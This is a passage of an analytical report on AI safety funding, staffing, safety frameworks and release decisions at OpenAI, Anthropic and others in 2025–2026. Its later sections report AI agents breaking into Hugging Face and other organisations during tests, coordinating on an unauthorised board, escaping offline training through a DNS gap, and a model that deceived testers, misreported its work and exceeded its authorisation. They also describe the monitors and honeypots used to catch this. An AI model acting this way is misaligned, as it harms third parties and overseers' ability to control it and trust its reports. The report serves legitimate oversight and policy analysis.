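Commitments also overstate what researchers can spend in a year. Coefficient Giving's total for 2026 includes large multi-year grants, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrustworthy models. If the average grant lasted two years, $1 billion in commitments would pay for $500 million of work a year.

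The biggest gap in the data is companies' own spending on safety. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for research and training in 2025. If a tenth of that went to safety, it would exceed everything Coefficient Giving committed that year, while a hundredth would be about what Tallinn's fund gave.

Spending on capability is easier to estimate. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. That is about 28 times the bulletin's total for all eleven funders. But a large part of OpenAI's computing power is used to answer customers' requests. If half of it goes to research and training, as in 2025, the ratio falls to 14. Some of that research is safety work, but nobody outside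 the company knows how much.

### How funders steer the work

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an open grant competition, in July 2025. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how it chose the first grantees. More than 800 teams applied. Staff judged each application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, picked 101, and helped those teams improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a board then chose 60 to share about £27 million.

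A call like this can attract people who had never worked on the subject. The winners include economists who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and physicists who want to make the outcome of training more predictable. But the criteria also discourage some useful work, such as repeating an earlier safety experiment on more models. That proposal would score well on feasibility but badly on innovation, although many published results rest on fewer than 30 models and need repeating.

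Coefficient Giving relies more on its own staff's judgement. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. That grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for an institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. Good ideas can start much sooner this way, but a few people's opinions about what matters then affect a large part of the field.

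Smaller funders also attach conditions. *Request for Proposals*, a Coefficient Giving call for work on AI governance, typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, which suits a policy study better than a ten-year research programme. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers money, office space and computing power, but prioritises people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. None of these conditions is unreasonable, but a researcher in Nairobi with a slow theoretical project would find few places to apply.

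According to the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving provided nearly three-quarters of the money in 2025 and will provide a little over half in 2026. If it halved its giving, the loss would exceed what Longview, the next largest funder, expects to give. As other funders grow, the field depends less on Coefficient Giving, but part of their money comes from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the value of OpenAI. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the AI Security Institute, takes money from companies whose models the institute tests. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also backers.

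Researchers also have to plan around funding that can disappear. In February 2026, the UK government announced a second round of the Alignment Project in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

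### Staff

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the most detailed public headcount, McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

McAleese listed every organisation he knew of and estimated how many people to count at each, using its staff page, its employees' LinkedIn profiles and its publications. He describes these estimates as intuitive guesses. His technical list has about 70 entries, ranging from the AI Security Institute with 50 people to single independent researchers. It includes some training programmes and forecasters, which a stricter count would leave out.

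Readers objected most to McAleese's figures for companies, which were 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, for a total of 90. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. McAleese replied that he had counted only teams working full time on safety or interpretability, and might have missed many people who sometimes work on it. If, for example, 200 engineers at these companies spent a quarter of their time on safety, they would add 50 full-time equivalents to his 90.

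McAleese probably missed people in universities as well. His list has only about 130 people in academic groups, yet most of the safety papers that the main machine-learning conferences accepted in 2026 had no recorded link to an established safety organisation or funder. Another reader noticed that McAleese's 2025 figures for past years were consistently higher than his 2022 figures for the same years, and asked whether he might still be undercounting by 50–100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff. McAleese thought part of the revision came from a change in his model, which now assumes that every organisation has always been as large as it is today.

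The same assumption makes his growth rate unreliable. He counts DeepMind's 30 people in every year since 2010, which inflates the early totals and makes later growth look slower. His fitted curve gives 21% a year for technical staff. His separate estimates of 300 people in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply 26%, but some of that increase comes from organisations he overlooked the first time. A reader estimated that capability research grows 30–40% a year. If the number of safety researchers kept growing at 25% a year and the number of capability researchers at 35%, the ratio of capability to safety researchers would rise by 36% in four years.

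Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated staffing at the companies and wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner has 300 to 400 seats. That is several times McAleese's figure for the companies and about a third of his figure for the whole field, so Olson and McAleese almost certainly used different definitions. Both estimates are still tiny for an industry of this size.

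Even with better access to staff lists, people inside and outside a company might disagree about whether a safety team still exists. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). When a company spreads safety specialists among its product teams, the number of safety teams falls, but the amount of safety work might fall, stay the same or rise.

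Headcounts also don't show which people are scarce. Many young researchers want to enter the field, and fellowships turn away most of their applicants. Organisations struggle far more to find experienced researchers who can supervise them, managers who can run a growing team, and people who can judge grant applications. If a fifth of McAleese's 600 technical staff could each supervise two newcomers, the field could take on 240 newcomers at a time. Money for 500 salaries wouldn't raise that limit until some of the 240 were ready to supervise others. Funders have the same problem. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact.

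### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved them to other work.

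For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI divided up its computing power every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but its leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Most of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days, though one said it had existed from the beginning. The sources were anonymous and sympathetic to the team, but OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and Leike's public statement that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power supports their account.

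OpenAI had never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth. The 20% was also a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's total then grew enormously. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, mainly from the electrical power that OpenAI says it uses.

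| End of year | OpenAI's computing power (H100 equivalents) | 20% of the 2023 amount, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 5.3% |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.2% |

Even on the most generous reading, a pledge that OpenAI kept in full would have given safety little more than 1% of the company's computing power by the end of 2025. If the pledge meant 5% a year, the figure would have been 0.3%. Both figures would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If OpenAI had instead pledged a fixed share of each year's computing power, safety's percentage would not have fallen as the total grew.

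A different 20% figure dates from August 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI introduced monitoring in which AI models watch other models during training and testing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed for some parts of training. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* explains that the increase applies only to the work the system covers. If the system covered a tenth of a company's computing, the total would rise by 2%. The extra computing power runs a safeguard, and a company could add it without doing any new safety research.

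Altman also said that month, in an interview thezvi quotes, that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he didn't say what share. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told The Irish Times (*OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, 2026) that long-term, foundational research accounts for most of the company's computing power and investment. That category includes work on making models more capable. Other people close to OpenAI said its leaders often refused computing power to researchers who did not work on language models. Safety teams are therefore not the only ones that can be refused computing power, which weakens the case for seeing the refusals of 2023 and 2024 as hostility to safety in particular.

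Experiments use a large share of an AI laboratory's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, with only 9.6% of it going to the final training runs of models it released. Safety researchers who want to test 20 versions of a method need a share of the same supply that capability researchers use for their own experiments.

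### Which experiments need a company's permission

Much safety research needs neither a huge budget nor a leading model. Whether researchers must rely on a company depends mostly on which parts of the model they need to see or change.

| Question | What the researcher needs | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Does this jailbreak work on a commercial chatbot? | An ordinary paid account | Anyone, within the terms of use |
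| Which internal activity controls refusal in a small model? | The model's weights | Anyone who downloads an open model |
| How much capability did safety training cost a closed model? | The version from before that training | The developer |
| When in training did a model begin to recognise tests? | Copies saved during training | The developer |
| Do agents misbehave when employees use them inside the company? | Internal records | The developer |

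Researchers can use open models instead of closed ones in some of these experiments. For example, they can give a small open model a hidden bad habit and test whether a method detects it. But the method may not work on a much larger model, and the behaviours that worry people most may appear only in the most capable systems.

Some companies have begun to give outside researchers access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site at the company. The pilot has procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. It could give METR some of the deep access to internal systems that METR has said outside testers need. However, OpenAI chooses which organisations take part, and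 these four can investigate questions that hundreds of other researchers can't.

Universities are also short of computing power. Nvidia has pledged $50 million worth a year for five years to British research on AI safety and security, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources*. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent, that would keep about 2,900 of them running all year. A university group could use them for experiments it could not otherwise afford, though OpenAI had about 600 times as much computing power as this at the end of 2025. The group would still lack access to a closed model's weights and training records.

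### Whether more input brings more safety

The Superalignment team is good evidence that a shortage of computing power can hold back safety research. It had well-known leaders, a staff of 25 and access to some of the best models in the world. It published a study in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that a lack of computing power had prevented its more ambitious projects. Those projects might have failed even with enough computing power.

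There are also signs that safety research could use more money. The Alignment Project turned down 41 of the 101 teams on its shortlist. Funding them all at the average grant of £450,000 would have cost about £18 million, less than the British government is now giving to study AI's effects on the economy. Reviewers may have had good reasons to reject many of them. Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more now than in two years, particularly if very powerful AI arrives soon, because organisations take months or years to hire and plan.

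In the discussion of his AI safety headcount, McAleese compared the field with projects such as the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers, and concluded that a few thousand talented, focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. He got the figures from ChatGPT, and the genome project had a clear endpoint, which AI safety lacks. A reader argued that having too few people on the problem would be much worse than having too many, which is a better point and doesn't depend on the comparison.

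But extra funding buys less research when salaries rise. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries so that they can compete with AI companies for talent. If an organisation's budget doubles and its cost per employee rises by 40%, its staff grows by only 43%. If the new staff come from other safety groups, the field hasn't grown. Hiring from capability teams would be worth more, since each move also takes a researcher away from capability work.

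Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that it expects to keep rejecting good proposals. It is giving more anyway, partly to build up organisations before an expected wave of new donations. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* makes a similar case for many small, early grants, though most are expected to achieve little. Early funding makes sense if founders and supervisors are scarce, because someone has to pay to train them years before they are useful. It would help much less with a project that needs a closed model's training records, which only the developer can provide.

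The choice of research problem can matter more than money, staff or computing power. If funders added $1 billion a year without considering which problems larger models will solve anyway, the field could grow much larger while safety made very little progress relative to capability.

Nobody has measured how much an extra million dollars improves safety. The AI Security Institute could start by tracking the 60 teams it funded and the 41 it rejected from the same shortlist, and comparing those with nearly equal review scores. If the rejected teams found money elsewhere and did the same work, the grants changed little. If they dropped the work, a committee could read what the funded teams produced and judge whether any developer could use it.

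## How test results enter decisions to train and release models

Safety research protects the public only if developers act on it. They can do so mainly when they decide whether to continue training a model and whether to release it. Several developers have published rules for these decisions, called safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published and updated a framework, and the institute urged the other four to publish a full one.

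### From a test to a decision

Under a typical framework, a test result leads to a decision in four steps.

1. Testers find out whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended computer.
2. They compare the result with a threshold, a level of capability that the framework describes in advance.
3. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, and testers try to defeat them.
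4. Senior staff decide whether to continue training the model, release it, restrict it or hold it back.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three early frameworks. All three called for tests that draw out a model's full capabilities, and they set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards were not good enough.

Thresholds are usually descriptions rather than numbers. OpenAI's framework has a High and a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a High model can write working remote attacks on well-defended systems using zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about), or give real help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The Critical threshold differs mostly in requiring more breadth and independence. A Critical model can find and exploit zero-days of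 every severity in many hardened critical systems with no human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

The Future of Life Institute wants companies to replace such descriptions with measurable thresholds. A number would be harder to dispute, but it has to come from a benchmark, and benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one test of writing cyberattacks, so a threshold based on that test could not have distinguished Astra from a stronger model.

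How test results affect the final decision depends on who has the authority to make it. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, describes a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI that evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and a committee of its board. Google DeepMind has several internal councils. Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. The Future of Life Institute objects that OpenAI's leaders can override the advisory group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release if the executives wanted to go ahead.

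### What each kind of test can justify

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous capability, but not that it lacks one. A single escape from a hardened browser proves that a model can do it, while a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been given poor tools, too little time or the wrong instructions. A success is therefore enough to require safeguards, but a failure supports release without them only if the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed. That is why testers often switch off a model's safeguards for these tests.

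If a model often goes beyond its instructions in a propensity test, that is a strong reason not to release it. A good result is a weaker reason to release it, because the model may have recognised the test, and customers will use it in situations that the testers didn't try.

Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model despite its protections. A developer needs them to justify releasing a dangerously capable model to a public that includes criminals, but they only cover attacks the testers thought of. They also provide little evidence about whether a model will exceed its instructions while working for an honest customer. Propensity tests don't replace them, because a customer can still trick a model with a perfect propensity score into helping with a crime.

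### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence.

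Astra got its perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had come across those flaws in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. On that version, Astra took control of the software far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra wrote an attack that escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

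A JavaScript engine, a browser and an operating system are a small sample of "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to make a judgement, and it chose the more cautious answer.

OpenAI still released Astra after it reached the Critical threshold, but under different conditions. The company said it had to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. To counter malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse more firmly. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

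This is a large improvement, but refusal alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. A separate filter that stopped nine in ten otherwise successful attempts would cut this to about 8%. OpenAI uses such filters, along with stricter limits for suspicious accounts. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who finds a jailbreak that gets past every layer can use it repeatedly until OpenAI notices.

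OpenAI also limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that safeguards on the general version may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action, but if software is using Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.

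OpenAI tested Astra's own behaviour by giving it very hard or impossible hacking tasks and planting "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into them in 56% of tests. Astra never tried, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. *Path to Astra* doesn't give the number of tests. If there were 100, Astra's true rate of attempts could still be as high as 3%.

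The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. OpenAI designed its honeypots after an incident in which its agents attacked the systems around a test. Both sets of results could be accurate, because training a model to avoid one form of misbehaviour may leave a related form untouched or even make it more common. A buyer who had read only OpenAI's account would have expected Astra to be safer than Sol in the institute's simulation too.

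### Safety cases

OpenAI's evidence on Astra consists of many separate results, and readers have to work out how together they support a decision. A safety case makes that reasoning explicit. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

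A safety case consists of a main claim, the smaller claims it is divided into, and evidence for each of them. The main evidence in *Path to Astra* fits this form fairly well, although OpenAI did not present Astra's release that way.

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users can't get serious help from Astra | It refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in jailbreak tests, and filters check the rest | Attackers find a method that OpenAI did not test |
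| Astra won't attack systems on its own initiative | It made no attempts in the honeypot tests | It behaves differently in other settings |
| If it does, OpenAI will stop it in time | Monitors check its reasoning and actions and can halt a task | Its reasoning doesn't reveal the plan, or the monitors miss the action |

The format makes it easier to find the weakest part of the argument. For example, the British result bears directly on the second claim, so the argument depends more on the third.

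Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the safety case method transfers easily to advanced AI. Engineers normally begin by defining the boundary of the system they are responsible for and the conditions in which people will use it, and they usually consider harm from intended use rather than from attack. An aircraft maker can list the weather and runways its aircraft will encounter, but the developer of a general-purpose agent can't list everything that customers will ask for and has to worry about attackers from the start. Long argues that anyone who tries to apply these methods to a highly capable AI system soon runs into unsolved scientific problems about how agents work. He also points out that safety assurance should begin with development and continue until the system goes out of use, so a document written just before release comes too late.

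In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an aspiration and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

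The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what such a case would cover. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, record how often it recognises that it is being tested, and stop training if that rate passes a set limit. They should hide its step-by-step reasoning from the automatic graders, so that training doesn't teach it to disguise that reasoning from human monitors. They should also use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes (the closed environments in which they run models), and store records where neither people nor agents can alter them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how a company uses or sells the finished model.

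By November, OpenAI had made part of this compulsory internally. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job that runs OpenAI's agents must be linked to an approved safety case. The link shows that the safety case exists and that somebody approved it, but reviewers still have to judge whether its argument is sound.

### Release by comparison

Anthropic used a shorter argument in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic states that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, a model already on general sale whose alignment risk it had judged to be very low. It also states that Opus 5 shows no new alignment properties of concern.

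Basing the assessment of Opus 5 on that of Fable 5 saves a lot of work and is reasonable for a small upgrade, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over. A model that is weaker overall can also be stronger at one dangerous task, so a developer still has to run the capability tests separately.

The method doesn't work for a model that is more capable than any already on the market. For its strongest models, Anthropic varies the safeguards instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also restricted Astra. Both developers limited what most customers can do with their models because of dangerous-capability test results, and both still earned money from those models.

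### A release stopped by alignment tests

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. The reason was how the model tended to behave rather than what it was capable of. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and according to Mint it sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe.

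Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. The trade-off she described is that a more persistent model finishes more work but is also more likely to carry on when it should stop and ask. Training that makes an agent more useful can therefore make it less safe, and a capability benchmark would record only the improvement.

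The decision shows that a propensity test can stop a release, although several things made the decision easier. A model that misleads its users is a bad product as well as a safety risk. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Sam Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also had a strong new model on sale already, and it hoped to train the same base model further for later versions. A company might find it much harder to hold back a model that customers loved and that rarely misbehaved.

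Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" but gave no figure. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI held the model to the same standard as GPT-6 Astra, or whether the next version will have to meet that standard. If OpenAI retrains the model and repeats the same tests until it passes, the scores will also become less informative, an instance of Goodhart's law.

### Tests that reached real systems

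In 2026, some tests caused the kind of harm they were meant to prevent. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking ExploitGym, a test in which they attack software. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

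On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One of them, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). ITPro reported that Irregular, an outside testing company, was the source of misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic (report linked in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

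Cyber tests are risky because testers remove a model's safeguards, give it good tools and tell it to attack something, so that they can measure everything it can do. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If that is right, the model was more dangerous in the test than in those products. Very hard tasks add to the risk, because an agent that can't solve one has a reason to look for another route to a high score, such as attacking the scoring program or the network around it.

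On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be training offline reached a public chatbot through a gap in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up web addresses. Monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

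Before it resumed frontier training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI now keeps frontier training off the live internet and separates it from other systems with several layers of barriers.

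OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room that can cut off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. However, most of the delay in September came between the alert and the decision, which Control Room does not shorten. OpenAI's proposal to pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time would address this delay more directly.

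Several developers' pauses have followed since the summer.

| Developer | What it stopped | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some frontier training, including part of Astra's | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI | A large reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New security requirements |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | The escape of 20 September |
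| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | A higher standard of safety, with no particular incident |

Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses when they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the break-in at Hugging Face was one of many cases.

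### The cost of stopping

Developers write, run and grade most of the tests that decide whether their models are released. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* explains how OpenAI's guidelines would handle this conflict of interest. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for a training run, and any one of them could veto the run. The safety case and any incident would also count in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for the run. Individual vetoes make it harder for a majority to approve a risky run despite objections. But all the reviewers work for a company that benefits from a faster schedule, and they would all rely on the same safety case.

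A promise made in advance could protect such decisions from commercial pressure. In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 removed that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

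The argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if its rivals carry on, and may leave the most advanced models to developers who take less care. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued more broadly in November that a halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

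The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called such changes a "moving goalpost" and said they had undermined safety frameworks across companies. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges too. A pledge that depends on having a lead is also weakest when competitors are closest, which is when a developer is most tempted to skimp on safety. Amodei himself says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for a pause may seldom hold.

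Yet both companies stopped work in the months that followed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay at the industry's current speed, and that he may extend it if he isn't satisfied by January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can't show why, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster. Developers can therefore pause voluntarily, but they choose when each pause starts and how much progress is enough to end it.

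### Grading companies from outside

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most detailed public comparison of how companies handle these decisions. For the summer 2026 edition, staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from published documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then across the six areas for an overall score, on a scale where a B is 3.0 and a C is 2.0.

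| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Small differences in the grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score was only 0.02 short of a C+. If one of the seven experts had raised one of OpenAI's six grades by a full letter, that could have closed the gap. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators. The large gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is much more reliable.

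The index measures disclosure as well as safety, so a careful company that publishes little will do badly. The institute can't verify what companies report, and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company can also run excellent tests and still score poorly on some indicators that reflect the institute's own priorities, such as whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled.

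The evidence for that edition ends on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's disclosure and the autumn pauses. OpenAI had the highest score for risk assessment, partly because it used a wide range of outside testers. Weeks later, its agents escaped from one of its own tests. The experts had graded how thoroughly companies assess risk, and that grade was of little use for predicting that the assessment itself could be dangerous.

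### Access, audits and law

An evaluator working inside a company can check claims that must be taken on trust in the index. The four organisations in OpenAI's pilot can see partly trained models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro. Apollo Research is to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is to study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

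The pilot also helps OpenAI meet a commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body for early 2027.

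State law goes further than these agreements because companies can't withdraw from it. The Future of Life Institute lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law, SB 315, among the laws in force or due to take effect. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

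An audit would be most useful where a developer's conclusion depends on unpublished figures, such as the number of honeypot tests behind GPT-6.1 Astra's result of zero, or the threshold that the model failed to meet. An auditor who sees only the finished safety case can check that its argument is consistent, but can't tell whether the developer left out an unfavourable test.

Courts may also force disclosures. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. A judge will now consider the evidence for those claims and OpenAI's answer to them.

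### Proposals for a common threshold

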